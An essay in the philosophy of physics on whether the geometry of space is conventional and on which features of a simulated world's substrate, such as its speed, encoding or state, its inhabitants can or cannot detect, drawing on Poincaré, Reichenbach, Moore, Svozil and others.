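Poincaré concludes that no experiment will ever contradict Euclid's axiom of parallels or Lobachevsky's. He thinks experiment can show which geometry is most convenient, and he expects people to go on choosing Euclid's because it is the simplest.

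The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the argument its standard form in 1928. He distinguished *differential* forces, which affect different materials differently, from *universal* forces, which affect all materials alike and which no wall can keep out. Ordinary heat is differential, since copper expands about twice as much as glass. But Reichenbach remarked that all materials might have had the same coefficient of expansion, in which case nothing would distinguish a field of heat from the geometry of space (quoted in Tasdan and Thébault, 2023, *Spacetime Conventionalism Revisited*).

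Reichenbach generalised step 5 into what he called "theorem θ". According to this theorem, whatever geometry our instruments show, we can hold that the actual geometry is any other we choose and that a universal force deforms the instruments enough to account for the difference. Mulder (2026) points out in *Conventionalism in general relativity?* that Reichenbach offered no proof. Reichenbach extrapolated from Poincaré, who had shown how to translate between the three geometries of constant curvature.

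Reichenbach thought physicists could still measure the geometry of space if they set universal forces to zero by definition, since their measurements would then pick out a single geometry. He saw this as a decision about what "same length" means, made before any measurement, much as somebody has to decide how long a metre is. In *Conventionalism and Modern Physics*, DiSalle points out that Poincaré and Reichenbach both allowed that there can be good reasons for choosing one geometry but denied that the evidence alone makes the choice. Critics often misread conventionalists as holding that one geometry is as good as another.

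### Einstein's reply

Einstein (1921), in *Geometry and Experience*, accepted much of this. He distinguished axiomatic geometry from practical geometry. Axiomatic geometry consists of definitions and deductions, and is certain because it makes no claim about physical things. Practical geometry is part of physics because it adds the claim that solid bodies fit together as the figures of a particular geometry do, which measurement can refute. Reichenbach drew the same distinction and, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hans Reichenbach*, complained that Kant and Poincaré had not drawn it carefully enough.

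Einstein granted Poincaré that, strictly speaking, only geometry and physical laws together can be tested against experience. A finished physics would describe a rod as a complicated arrangement of atoms, and the rod's behaviour would follow from the theory without a separate assumption. But physics was far from finished, so he saw no choice but to treat rods and clocks as basic for the time being. He added that he could not have formulated the theory of relativity without doing so.

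Einstein also had evidence that rods and clocks can be trusted in this way. Two rods that match once will match whenever they meet again, whatever has happened to them in between. The same holds for clocks, since atoms of one element emit light at the same sharp frequencies regardless of where they have been. Hermann Weyl proposed a theory in 1918 in which a clock's rate could depend on the route it had taken. Einstein objected that the spectral lines of a gas would then be blurred.

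This evidence is strong against differential forces and against anything that has a lasting effect on a rod. It has no bearing on universal forces, because two rods in the heated sphere also match whenever they meet.

### Is a force that acts on everything a force?

Newtonian gravity accelerates all bodies alike, and nothing can shield a body from it. Physicists called it a force for two centuries, so its universality can't have disqualified it from being one. But that universality did make gravity the only force Einstein could absorb into geometry.

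Weatherall and Manchak (2013), in *The Geometry of Conventionality*, make a sharper objection to Reichenbach's proposal. As physicists use the word, a force produces acceleration, and the total force on a body is zero exactly when the body does not accelerate. Reichenbach defined his universal force as the difference between two *metrics*, the rules that assign lengths and durations in the two geometries. Weatherall and Manchak construct a pair of spacetimes whose metrics agree all along a particle's path, so Reichenbach's force is zero everywhere on that path. Yet the particle moves freely in one geometry and accelerates in the other, so the universal force cannot account for the acceleration in the way an ordinary force would.

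Some of Reichenbach's sympathisers have therefore dropped the word "force". Rudolf Carnap preferred "universal effect", and Tasdan and Thébault follow him. "Effect" seems right for the heated sphere, where the heat changes the size of bodies without pushing them anywhere. But the new name only removes the objection to the old one, and doesn't help the inhabitants find out whether the effect exists. Weatherall and Manchak also think that having to postulate a new kind of thing makes conventionalism less attractive.

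### Is the simpler account more likely to be true?

The inhabitants can describe their world as an infinite hyperbolic space, or as a finite Euclidean ball with a temperature field that shrinks everything. Both accounts make the same predictions, but the first doesn't need the temperature field. If simplicity is evidence of truth, the inhabitants should believe the first account.

Clark Glymour applied this kind of argument to two real theories, Newton's theory of gravity and a geometrical version of it in which falling bodies move freely through a curved spacetime. Both predict the same observations, but the geometrical version assumes strictly less, so Glymour held that the same evidence confirms it better.

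Conventionalists reply that simplicity is a reason to use a theory rather than a reason to believe it. Dürr and Read take this view in *Reconsidering Conventionalism*, and ask anyone who disagrees to show that simple theories are more often true. Simpler theories do have a record of doing better, but it comes from cases in which the rivals eventually made different predictions that could be checked. When two theories agree on every possible observation, no observation can show that the simpler one did better, so extending the record to such cases takes an additional assumption.

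In Poincaré's story the simpler account is false, because he stipulates that the ball and the heat are there. How serious this error is for an embedded agent depends on what the agent wants to know. Suppose that the world runs on a computer that stores each position as a point in a Euclidean ball. The programmer could use Poincaré's ball, in which light follows circular arcs, or Beltrami's, in which it follows chords. A place halfway to the surface in Poincaré's ball lies four fifths of the way out in Beltrami's. The inhabitants' measurements are the same in both, so the hyperbolic geometry is a structural fact and the position in the ball is an artefact of one realisation. An inhabitant who drops the heat for the sake of simplicity has the structural facts right, but would be wrong to infer that there is no ball.

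### Is the trade always available?

Step 5 of the argument is a mathematical claim, and Poincaré had checked it only for spaces of constant curvature. The editors' notes to *Geometry and Experience* cite Michael Friedman's point that Einstein never faced Poincaré's choice between equivalent geometries. In general relativity the curvature isn't constant.

Weatherall and Manchak ask whether a universal force can still compensate for a change of geometry if it has to resemble the forces of standard physics. They model it on the electromagnetic field, where the force on a charged particle depends linearly on the particle's velocity. They find that a field of this type can always make up the difference between two geometries in Newtonian physics, but not always in relativity.

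In Newtonian physics, lengths and durations don't determine which motions count as unaccelerated. You can say that a falling apple accelerates through flat spacetime because gravity pulls it, or that it moves freely through curved spacetime and the apple still on the tree is the one being pushed. Weatherall and Manchak prove that these are two of a continuum of options. For every standard of unaccelerated motion that fits the given lengths and durations, exactly one force field yields the same trajectories, and it acts like an electromagnetic field for which all bodies carry the same charge. The curvature of Newtonian spacetime is to that extent conventional. This freedom differs from the one Poincaré described, because every option in the continuum assigns the same lengths to rulers.

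In relativity, the metric fixes the standard of unaccelerated motion, so changing that standard requires changing the metric, and with it lengths and durations. Weatherall and Manchak consider the mildest change, which multiplies all lengths and durations at a point by a factor Ω that varies smoothly from point to point and leaves the paths of light unchanged. Poincaré's heat changes spatial distances in this way, since the inhabitants' distances are the Euclidean ones multiplied by 1/(1 − *r*²/*R*²).

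Now take a body that moves freely under the old metric with velocity ξ. Under the new metric it has the acceleration

*a* = Ω⁻³ [ξ(ξ·∇Ω) − ∇Ω],

where ∇Ω describes how fast Ω changes and in which direction. The first term contains the velocity twice. A field of the electromagnetic type uses the velocity only once, so the forces it exerts at two velocities μ and η determine the force at any combination α(μ + η). The formula gives something else for the combination, because multiplying it out produces mixed terms in μ and η that the linear rule cannot supply. Unless Ω is constant, which would only be a change of units, no field of the required type exists.

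Weatherall and Manchak do not claim to have refuted conventionalism. They point out that a more complicated field, which uses the velocity twice, can always compensate for a change of geometry. In their view, one can be a conventionalist about anything by postulating enough, such as an evil demon. They compare how much a conventionalist must postulate in two theories and find that relativity requires more.

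### What the conventionalists answer

Dürr and Ben-Menahem (2022), in *Why Reichenbach wasn't entirely wrong, and Poincaré was almost right*, reply that Weatherall and Manchak's conditions are too narrow. The conventionalist need not use a rescaled version of the old metric, stay within Riemannian geometry, or represent a universal influence by a field that resembles electromagnetism. They argue that dropping any of these conditions may allow alternatives.

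Mulder separates two claims. The first is that every spacetime has at least *some* rival geometry that fits the same observations. The second, theorem θ, is that *any* geometry can fit them. Weatherall and Manchak's result leaves the first claim open, since a rival might exist among metrics they did not consider. If universal influences must be standard forces, the result defeats the second claim. Considering more geometries would not save it, because they would still include the ones that can't replace one another. The only way to save theorem θ is to deny that the influence must be a standard force, which Mulder thinks Reichenbach would probably have done.

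So the unrestricted claim holds only if unusual influences are allowed. The modest claim has better support, because physicists have found serious candidates for a rival geometry while doing ordinary physics. In general relativity, gravity is curvature. A theory called teleparallel gravity has no curvature in its account of parallel directions and instead describes gravity using *torsion*, which means, roughly, that a small parallelogram fails to close. It matches general relativity's predictions. Mulder also describes a third version, in which lengths change when carried from place to place. He notes that torsion is not a standard force, since it appears in the equation of motion with two factors of the velocity.

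Dürr and Read base their conventionalism on rivals of this sort. They are realists about most of physics, but decline to call a geometrical statement true or false when a complete rival theory contradicts it and fits the same evidence. An invented demon would not count as a rival theory, so their position depends on what physicists find. They accept that a later theory could decide between two rivals by containing one and excluding the other. Their position also depends on whether teleparallel gravity is a different theory or only general relativity in another notation, and philosophers disagree about that.

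Roberts (2025), in *The conventionality of geometry is merely incomplete*, extends Weatherall and Manchak's result to metrics that are not rescalings of each other. Mulder cautions that Roberts uses a slightly different rule for measuring velocities in the new geometry, so the older result does not simply follow from the newer one. Roberts argues more broadly that where a real choice of geometry remains, the physics is incomplete. For example, within the physics of our four-dimensional spacetime, one could add extra dimensions of space more or less at will. Kaluza–Klein theory, which adds a fifth dimension to account for electromagnetism, removes that choice by giving the dimension its own laws.

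Roberts is convincing about differences that some further theory could connect to the rest of physics. In those cases, a freedom of choice hints at where to look for that theory. But nothing guarantees that the missing theory has consequences the inhabitants of the heated sphere can observe, so his argument may not help them.

### How the inhabitants could find out

The disguise in the heated sphere is only as good as Poincaré's laws, and each of them is a place where it could slip.

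The most instructive slip would be a single material that expands differently. Suppose an alloy shrinks only nine tenths as much as everything else. An inhabitant cuts a rod of it to match an ordinary rod at the centre and carries both outwards. Halfway to the surface the alloy rod is 3% longer than the ordinary one, and at 0.9*R* it is 43% longer. A material unaffected by heat would be even more useful. Rods made of it would give only 0.9*R* for the radius that ordinary rods measure as 1.47*R*, and a ratio of circumference to diameter of 3.14 for every circle.

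An inhabitant could still insist that space is hyperbolic and that the alloy swells. This is consistent, but it now requires extra assumptions. Hyperbolic space has no special points, while the mismatch between the rods grows with distance from one particular place. If ρ is the distance from that place by ordinary rulers, the alloy rod is longer than the ordinary one by a factor of 1 + 0.1 sinh²(ρ/*R*), and the inhabitants can calculate *R* from the way this factor grows. They can also calculate *R* from the curvature they measured with ordinary rulers alone. The heat explains why the two values agree, whereas the agreement is a coincidence if space is hyperbolic and the alloy swells.

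Poincaré also assumes that bodies take on the local temperature instantly. If they needed a few minutes, a ruler carried quickly from the centre would arrive too long and then shrink beside the local ones. An ordinary thermometer would read the same everywhere, because mercury rises in a glass tube only if it expands more than the glass, and in the heated sphere the two expand equally. But real heat also melts ice and speeds up chemical reactions. Poincaré's heat must have no such effects, or the inhabitants would notice that lakes farther from the centre were frozen.

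His laws cover solid bodies and light but not, for example, the motion of a thrown stone. If a stone travelled outwards in a straight line at a steady speed, as seen from outside, inhabitants at 0.9*R* would measure its speed as more than five times what it was at the centre, assuming that the heat doesn't affect their clocks. For the distortion to stay hidden, the stone would have to slow down by just the right amount, and so would every other moving thing.

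In a physical ball with physical heat, all these exact matches would be a series of unlikely coincidences, so the inhabitants could reasonably doubt that they had occurred. That reasoning is much weaker if the world runs on a computer. A programmer who wants a hyperbolic world writes one rule for distance, and every rod, ray and stone in the program uses it. Everything then shrinks alike without any coincidence, and no unusual alloy exists unless the programmer adds an exception or makes a mistake.

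## Which features of the substrate can no experiment inside reveal?

If a programmer writes a single rule for distance, no inhabitant can detect Poincaré's ball, whatever instruments they build. A short proof extends this result to many other features of a substrate, such as its speed and how it stores the world, and covers experiments that nobody has thought of yet.

### The proof

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a row of students, each student's hat depends on what their neighbours wore to the previous class. Let *s* be the complete state of the school at the start of a class, including everyone's homework, mood and hat. Let *F* be whatever takes that state from one second to the next. If classes start an hour apart, *F* acts *k* = 3600 times between them.

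The world that the students carry out contains only hats. Let *p* be the rule that reads off from the state of the school who is wearing one, and let *f* be the hat rule. Then *p* is a *factor map* if, for every state *s*,

*p*(*F*ᵏ(*s*)) = *f*(*p*(*s*)).

You can let the school run for an hour and then look at the hats, or look at the hats now and apply the hat rule on paper, and you get the same answer.

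The equation for one class then extends to any number of classes: *p*(*F*ⁿᵏ(*s*)) = *f*ⁿ(*p*(*s*)) for every *n*. For *n* = 0, both sides are *p*(*s*). Suppose the equation holds for some *n*, and let *u* = *F*ⁿᵏ(*s*) be the state of the school after *n* classes. The equation for one class applies to every state of the school, including *u*, so *p*(*F*⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ᵏ(*s*)) = *p*(*F*ᵏ(*u*)) = *f*(*p*(*u*)) = *f*(*f*ⁿ(*p*(*s*))) = *f*ⁿ⁺¹(*p*(*s*)), which is the claim for *n* + 1.

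Let *s* and *s*′ be two states of the substrate with the same hats, so that *p*(*s*) = *p*(*s*′). After *n* steps, both give the world state *f*ⁿ(*p*(*s*)), so the two world histories are identical. If an agent lives in this world and its records are facts of the world, the records are identical too. An experiment is also part of the history, from the agent's decision to run it to its note of the result, so it must come out the same in both.

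The argument also applies to two different substrates. If a field of light bulbs and a laptop each have a factor map onto Life and start with the same Life pattern, they produce the same Life history.

Several features of a substrate are therefore invisible from inside. One is its speed, since *k* does not appear on the right-hand side. *k* can even change from step to step, so somebody can stop a program for a year and resume it, and no record inside will show a gap. The encoding is also invisible, because *p* could map either a high or a low voltage to a live cell. The storage location is invisible too, because a program can move the whole grid to another part of the memory between steps, as long as *p* reads it from there.

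The physicist Svozil reaches a similar conclusion in *Computational universes* with a different argument. Any universal computer can emulate any other, apart from differences in efficiency, so he thinks it is "not really important" which hardware carries out a computed universe. His argument explains why a world can have so many substrates. Its inhabitants cannot tell these substrates apart because of the factor map.

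An inhabitant could still guess correctly that its world runs on a laptop. But if the same world ran on light bulbs instead, the inhabitant would still believe it ran on a laptop, and for the same reasons.

### Where the proof can fail

The equation has to hold exactly, and a detail too small to see at first can still show up later. Svozil's *Physical Unknowables* describes a world whose state is an endless string of binary digits after a point. At every step the first digit disappears and the others move up one place. An instrument shows only the first two digits. It shows 01 for both 0.0110… and 0.0101…, but one step later it shows 11 for the first and 10 for the second. Reading off two digits is not a factor map, because the next reading depends on the third digit. Every digit hidden at the start eventually appears on the instrument.

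The inhabitants of such a world could detect a substrate that rounds. Suppose a computer keeps fifty digits and fills the empty places at the end with zeros. The instrument then reads 00 from the fiftieth step on, and the inhabitants can work out how many digits the computer stores by counting the steps until the reading settles at 00.

For the substrate to stay hidden, the world must also be closed, meaning that its next state depends only on its present one. If another program writes to the memory that holds a Game of Life grid, cells will switch on without the neighbours that Conway's rule requires, and an inhabitant who knows the rule can notice. If that program runs every thousand steps, the inhabitants will find a regularity that the rule does not explain.

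The agent's records have to be in the world as well. Alexei can notice that his game is running slowly because his memory is in his head and the game is on the console. Emmy could notice her world running slowly only if a wire connected her to an outside clock, and then her world would no longer be closed.

If the laws are probabilistic, the proof needs a small change. All substrate states with the same image under *p* must have the same probability of moving into some substrate state that realises a given world state. Each possible record then has the same probability on both substrates, though the records may differ on a particular run.

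### Life inside Life

People have built a substrate on which all of this can be checked. The wiki page *OTCA metapixel* describes a pattern that Brice Due built in the Game of Life between autumn 2005 and spring 2006, a block of 2048 × 2048 cells that behaves like a single cell. From far enough away, on and off blocks look clearly different. A plane tiled with these blocks runs a second Game of Life on top of the first. The inner game advances one step every 35,328 outer generations, according to *Life Universe* (2023), a technical explanation of a program that displays these worlds. Ghassaei (2020) shows a 15 × 15 array of blocks running Kok's galaxy, a pattern that repeats every eight steps, or 282,624 outer generations.

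Here *F* and *f* are the same rule, *k* is 35,328, and *p* gives each block's state, on or off, at the start of its cycle. An inhabitant made of blocks and an observer of the outer grid would measure the inner world as follows.

| | In outer cells and generations | In inner cells and steps |
|---|---|---|
| Width of an inner cell | 2048 cells | 1 cell |
| Length of an inner step | 35,328 generations | 1 step |
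| Time an inner glider takes to move one inner cell along the diagonal | 141,312 generations | 4 steps |
| Inner speed limit | 1/17.25 cell per generation | 1 cell per step |

Influences in the outer world can travel one cell per generation, which is 17.25 times the inner speed limit. An inhabitant of the inner world can't discover this difference by measuring its own speed limit, because an inner clock can tick at most once every 35,328 generations and an inner ruler can measure only in units of 2048 cells. With these instruments, the inhabitant gets exactly one inner cell per inner step, just as an inhabitant of the outer world would get one outer cell per generation.

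The inner Life could contain metapixels of its own. One step on that third level would take 35,328², or about 1.25 billion, generations of the lowest level, and its speed limit would be about 1/298 of the lowest level's. Inhabitants of all three levels would measure the same limit in their own units, so they couldn't find out how many levels lie beneath them. They also couldn't infer that the next level down is a Game of Life. The metapixel can emulate any automaton of the same general type, so an inner world with quite different laws could run on the same outer world.

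The proof covers only outer states made of intact, synchronized blocks. If a stray outer glider drifts in among the blocks, it will probably break the first machinery it hits, and the inhabitants will see a cell that no longer obeys Conway's rule. The glider itself does not appear in their world, because *p* depends only on whether each block is on or off.

### If everything doubled overnight

Around 1755 the Jesuit physicist Roger Boscovich argued that nobody would notice if the whole world changed size. Svozil quotes him as saying that we cannot observe a movement we share with the universe, even if everything stretches or shrinks by any amount. In a popular version of the idea, every length doubles overnight, including the length of every ruler.

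Whether anyone notices a doubling of all lengths depends on what else changes. Suppose all masses and constants of nature stay the same. The Earth's surface gravity is *g* = *GM*/*R*², so doubling the radius *R* reduces *g* to a quarter of its value. A pendulum of length *l* has period 2π√(*l*/*g*), so with *l* doubled as well, its period grows by a factor of √8, or about 2.83.

To detect this, an observer needs a second clock that slows by a different factor, such as a pulse of light bouncing between two mirrors. The mirrors are now twice as far apart and the speed of light is the same, so this clock slows by a factor of only 2. In the morning, the pendulum runs slower than the light clock by a factor of 1.41.

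Nobody would need a pendulum to detect the stretching, because the constants of nature also fix the sizes of atoms. A hydrogen atom stretched to twice its width would hold about 3.4 electronvolts more energy than a normal one, roughly a hundred times its thermal energy at room temperature. Atoms would shrink back to their usual size and release the extra energy, with disastrous effects on everything made of them.

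A doubling of every length stays hidden only if the constants change to compensate. If masses and the speed of light stay the same, the gravitational constant, Planck's constant and the strength of the electrical attraction between given charges must all double, and the nuclear forces must change to match. Gravity at the surface then falls to half its old value, instead of the quarter it would fall to if the gravitational constant were unchanged, and pendulums, light clocks and atoms all slow down by a factor of exactly 2. An inhabitant who measures the constants with the new rulers and clocks will find the old values.

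A programmer could make this change by doubling every stored coordinate and duration and rescaling the constants to match. This would change only the encoding, which a new factor map would account for, and the world would go on as before. If the programmer doubled only the coordinates, the world itself would change, and its inhabitants could detect the difference.

How much must change to hide a doubling of all distances depends on the laws. In a world with no forces except Newton's gravity, the constants could stay as they are. If all distances double and all motions take 2.83 times as long, planets still obey Newton's laws, because 2.83 is the factor required by Kepler's rule relating the size of an orbit to its period. This is why the pendulum slowed by the same factor. *When Scale is Surplus* (2021) studies this relationship, called dynamical similarity, and describes it as long recognised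 but under-appreciated. The doubling is detectable in our world because it also contains light and atoms, which would have to slow down by other factors.

### Does a symmetry always hide something?

A *symmetry* of the laws is a transformation that turns every history they allow into another history they allow. The usual example is moving the whole universe a metre to the left. Physicists and philosophers often argue that nobody can measure a quantity that a symmetry changes. A measuring device obeys the laws too, so we can apply the symmetry to the device together with what it measures. If its reading stays the same although the quantity has changed, the device does not measure that quantity.

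This is close to the proof about factor maps, but it assumes that the reading stays the same. Moving everything a metre to the left seems to leave a pointer at the same mark on its dial, but we would fail to notice the move only if we read instruments by the relations between their parts and can't simply see where in absolute space the pointer is. John T. Roberts raised a related puzzle in 2008. One can define the symmetries of space and time as the transformations that preserve the laws, or as those that preserve what we observe. The definitions differ in meaning but seem to pick out the same transformations, and Roberts thought this coincidence needed an explanation.

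Shamik Dasgupta proposed in 2016 that a symmetry should be defined as preserving both the laws and the observations. Under this definition, any feature that a symmetry changes is unobservable. Critics object that this makes symmetries superfluous, because one must already know what is observable to identify them, and that all that remains is the advice not to believe in things nobody can detect.

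A change can preserve the laws and still be observable. Doubling every displacement of an ideal spring gives another motion that the law of the spring allows, so the doubling is a symmetry, yet anyone with a ruler can tell a swing of two centimetres from one of four. *Implicit and Formal Symmetries* (Murgueitio Ramírez, 2026) discusses symmetries of the spring and a similar case from Gordon Belot, in which certain symmetries of the equations for a planet's motion turn a circular orbit into an elongated one. Astronomers since Kepler have measured how elongated orbits are.

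The ruler can detect the change because the symmetry applies only to the spring. If we also double the ruler and everything else, and adjust the constants to suit, nobody can detect the change, as in the overnight doubling. In *Observability, redundancy and modality for dynamical symmetry transformations*, Wallace (2019) therefore argues that whether a symmetry makes something unobservable depends on how the symmetry extends to other systems, particularly measuring devices. An embedded agent's measuring devices include its own body.

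Murgueitio Ramírez also finds cases where nobody can detect a difference even though the usual symmetry is missing. The equation for waves on a string changes form when the string is described from a frame moving along it. Yet a passenger in a closed railway carriage can't find the train's speed by plucking a string. Murgueitio Ramírez concludes that philosophers have treated two notions as one. A formal symmetry leaves an equation unchanged when we substitute new coordinates. An implicit symmetry lets us use the same equation in many frames, as the passenger does by measuring positions from the carriage walls. Only implicit symmetry explains why experiments in the carriage come out the same at any steady speed.

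The electric potential may be the best example in physics of something that exists only in the notation. The field around a charged metal sphere is the same whether we set the potential far away to zero or to a thousand volts. A program that stores potentials has to choose a value, and no inhabitant will ever learn which. Earman, in *Evaluating the Symmetry to Reality Inference*, accepts that there is good reason to treat such descriptions as describing the same reality, but denies that we may do so for every symmetry. Murgueitio Ramírez thinks we first have to find out by experiment and theory which quantities we can measure. An agent therefore can't identify everything hidden from it just by inspecting its equations, because it also has to understand how its instruments work.

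### A machine with an unknowable past

The speed of the substrate makes no difference to anything inside the world. But some things that no experiment can reveal do make a difference inside. In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore described a small machine for which this is true. An agent therefore can't assume that whatever it can't find out belongs to the substrate and can be ignored.

The machine has four internal states, two buttons and a lamp. The lamp is on only in state 4.

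| Present state | Lamp | State after button 0 | State after button 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | off | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | off | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | on | 2 | 2 |

Suppose you find such a machine with its lamp off and want to know whether it is in state 1, 2 or 3. Pressing button 0 sends both state 1 and state 3 to state 4, so the lamp comes on in either case and nothing you do afterwards can tell you which state the machine was in. Pressing button 1 creates the same problem for states 1 and 2, because it sends both to state 3. If the machine started in state 1, your first press therefore destroys the information you need, whichever button you choose.

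Yet for any two of the states, some experiment can tell them apart. Button 0 separates state 2 from the other two, and button 1 separates state 3 from the other two. *Inexhaustible uncertainty* states Moore's theorem this way: there is a machine in which one can distinguish every pair of states, but no experiment can determine its starting state. The starting state matters because it determines whether the lamp comes on at the next press.

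Svozil describes what may be the simplest machine with this property. It has three states, and you test it by guessing which one it is in. The machine answers yes or no, then moves to the state you guessed. After a no, you can no longer find out which of the other two states it was in. Svozil calls this "computational complementarity", a term that *Inexhaustible uncertainty* traces to Finkelstein and Finkelstein. The term alludes to complementarity in quantum mechanics, where measuring a particle's position disturbs its momentum.

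Moore distinguished experiments on a single machine from experiments on any number of identical copies. With two copies in the same state, you can press button 0 on one and button 1 on the other, and the two lamps together identify the state. Svozil argues that an embedded observer often has only one machine to work with. In our world, for example, nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. Reversing the experiment doesn't help an observer who is part of the same reversible world, because it restores the machine only by erasing what the observer has learned.

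In another of Svozil's examples, from *Physical Unknowables*, the limitation lies in the observer's instruments. An urn contains black balls, each printed with a 0 or 1 in red and a 0 or 1 in green. Red glasses show you only the red symbol, and green glasses only the green one. You can't identify a ball with one pair, but you can change glasses or take them off. If you were born with red glasses that you could not remove, the green symbols would be as hidden from you as the initial state of Moore's machine. They would still be on the balls, and someone without those glasses could read them to you.

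Svozil concludes that complementarity is a generic property of all computational universes, because every universal computer can simulate machines like Moore's. *Undecidability everywhere?* describes the same three-state machine. Svozil's conclusion is too strong if it means that inhabitants will meet such limits everywhere. The argument shows only that every such universe can contain a machine of this kind, and an inhabitant may be able to open the machine and examine its parts. The limit becomes serious when the inhabitant has nothing finer than the machine to examine it with. In Life, an agent can examine a pattern only by letting other patterns of cells react with it, which may change the pattern.

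Moore also proved that, for any machine and any finite set of experiments on it, a different machine would have given the same results, although further experiments could distinguish the two. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (2012) explains that the rule we infer from our observations may be complete, or may be part of the rule of a larger machine with states we have never seen. For example, a Life program might make an exception for one arrangement of a thousand cells that has not yet occurred. Unlike the speed of the laptop, this exception would be a fact of the world. An agent could discover it by building the right arrangement, but there will always be arrangements the agent has not tried.

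### What an observer cannot record about its own world

Even an agent that knew all the laws could not know everything about the present state of its world. Thomas Breuer proved in *The impossibility of accurate state self-measurements* (1995) that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains it.

*Quantum measurements, Information, and Dual States Representations* treats a measurement from inside as a map from the states of the whole system to the states of the observer. An observer's records are part of its own state. If two states of the whole system differ only outside the observer, its records are the same in both, so *Irreversibility, Information and Randomness in Quantum Measurements* (2012) calls the two states indistinguishable to that observer.

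If an observer occupied 50 cells of a 100-cell Life world, which is far too small for a real observer, each state of its cells would be compatible with 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, states of the other 50. The observer's state therefore couldn't distinguish all the states of the world. More memory wouldn't help, because it would be made of cells that are also part of the world. Likewise, if an agent's memory is only part of the agent, it can't distinguish all the agent's states, so such an agent can't keep a complete record of the current state of its own hardware.

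Under the theorem, no observer can distinguish *all* states, but an observer could still know some of them if it did not rely on measurement alone. If the agent in the small world knew that the other 50 cells were empty at the start and that nothing had reached them since, it could infer their present state exactly. That inference would depend on its beliefs about the past and the laws, which its records could not confirm because they would look the same if those beliefs were wrong.

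Breuer's result holds for both classical and quantum systems, whether or not their laws involve chance. It implies that an observer cannot measure the quantum correlations between itself and something outside it. *Quantum measurements, Information, and Dual States Representations* accepts the theorem but rejects Breuer's further claim that an observer inside a quantum system cannot tell a pure state, which is as sharply defined as quantum mechanics allows, from a statistical mixture of such states.

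Nobody inside a world can learn how fast its substrate runs. But a second observer may be able to record many of the things that the first cannot record under Breuer's theorem, including the state of the first observer's memory. If the two combine their records, they form a single larger observer, and the theorem applies to the pair.

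## Can observers made of a medium detect the medium?

The proof about factor maps covers worlds that are exactly closed, like a Game of Life running on a laptop. Suppose instead a world consists of sound waves in a tank of water. The water has a state of rest, and a physicist beside the tank can see whether a pattern of waves is moving through the water or staying still. If an agent made of these waves could find this out too, it would have discovered its substrate.

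Svozil (1996), in *Time generated by intrinsic observers*, quotes a related scenario that the mathematician John Casti put to him in 1995. Casti's creatures may be carbon-based like us, but they cannot sense light or any other electromagnetic radiation, and they learn about the world mainly through sound. Casti expects them to believe that no material object can exceed the speed of sound. We know they would be wrong, and he suggests that creatures somewhere may think we are making the same mistake about the speed of light.

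### Clocks on a grid

How would space and time look to creatures that have to build their clocks from whatever moves in their world? Svozil lists earlier work on embedded observers, from Boscovich in the eighteenth century to Tommaso Toffoli's 1978 discussion of the observer's role in uniform systems. His own example is a one-dimensional cellular automaton in which a signal he calls a ray moves one cell per step. A clock consists of two mirrors, a ray bouncing between them and a digit that goes up by one at every return.

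To synchronise two clocks A and B, the inhabitants use the convention that Einstein adopted for light. They send a ray from A when its clock shows *t*(A). B reflects the ray when its own clock shows *t*(B), and the ray gets back to A at *t*(A′). The clocks are synchronised if the ray appears to take equally long both ways:

*t*(B) − *t*(A) = *t*(A′) − *t*(B).

Svozil then lets both clocks move to the right by one cell every three steps. If they keep the settings they had at rest, a ray leaves A at 1, reaches B at 4 and returns at 5, because B moves away from the outgoing ray and A moves toward the returning one. The inhabitants don't know that they are moving, so they conclude that A's clock is wrong and set it forward by one. The readings are now 2, 4 and 6, which satisfy the equation, but the two clocks no longer agree when viewed from the grid.

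If we ignore the graininess of the cells, the moving inhabitants' coordinates *x*′ and *t*′ follow from those of the grid:

*t*′ = (*t* − *vx*)/√(1 − *v*²),  *x*′ = (*x* − *vt*)/√(1 − *v*²),

where *v* is their speed as a fraction of the ray's. These are the Lorentz transformations of Einstein's special theory of relativity, with the ray in place of light.

The formulas of relativity follow once the automaton's inhabitants assume that rays have the same speed for everyone and that uniform motion looks uniform to everyone. They can adopt the assumption about rays by convention. Svozil does not claim to have rebuilt relativity, and the automaton's other laws may still look different to a moving inhabitant. Whether the grid stays hidden depends on whether clocks and rulers match the convention without being adjusted.

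### An interferometer made of sound

In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists then believed carried light. Their interferometer split a beam of light, sent the halves along two perpendicular arms to mirrors, and brought the reflections together. If the device moves through a medium, light should take longer to make the round trip in the direction of motion than the one across it, and turning the device should shift the interference pattern. Michelson and Morley did not find the shift they expected.

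We can work out the same experiment for sound. Let the speed of sound be 1 and each arm half a unit long, so that a round trip takes 1 unit of time when the device is at rest. Then suppose the device moves at *v* = 0.6 parallel to one arm.

- Along the motion, the sound gains on the far mirror at a speed of only 0.4 and takes 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. On the way back it closes in on the near end at 1.6 and takes 0.5/1.6 = 0.3125. The round trip takes 1.5625.
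- Across the motion, the sound has to travel diagonally to keep up with the mirrors. This leaves a speed of √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8 for the crossing itself, and the round trip takes 1/0.8 = 1.25.

With steel arms, the echoes return at different times, which reveals the motion. But steel comes from outside the medium, and Barceló and Jannes (2007), in *A real Lorentz-FitzGerald contraction*, argue that an inhabitant of the medium could not have any. Their inhabitants build everything from quasi-particles, collective disturbances of a medium that behave like particles. Barceló and Jannes assume that some quasi-particles have mass, and so can be at rest, and that these interact through the medium's sound-like fields, much as charges interact through the electromagnetic field.

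The field of a moving source falls off faster along its motion than across it, by the factor γ = 1/√(1 − *v*²), which is 1.25 at *v* = 0.6. Suppose two "quasi-atoms" at rest settle at the distance *a*₀ where their energy *E*(*a*) is lowest. When they move along the line joining them, their energy at distance *a* becomes *E*(γ*a*), which is lowest at *a* = *a*₀/γ. The arm along the motion therefore shrinks to 0.8 of its rest length, and its round trip takes 0.8 × 1.5625 = 1.25 times as long as at rest.

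| | Round trip along the motion | Round trip across the motion |
|---|---|---|
| At rest | 1 | 1 |
| At 0.6, steel arms | 1.5625 | 1.25 |
| At 0.6, arms of quasi-atoms | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The echoes now return together whichever way the inhabitants turn the device. They also cannot notice that both trips take 1.25 instead of 1, because a clock that works by bouncing sound slows by the same factor. They will conclude that there is no medium and, if they have never encountered anything faster than sound, that the speed of sound is an absolute limit.

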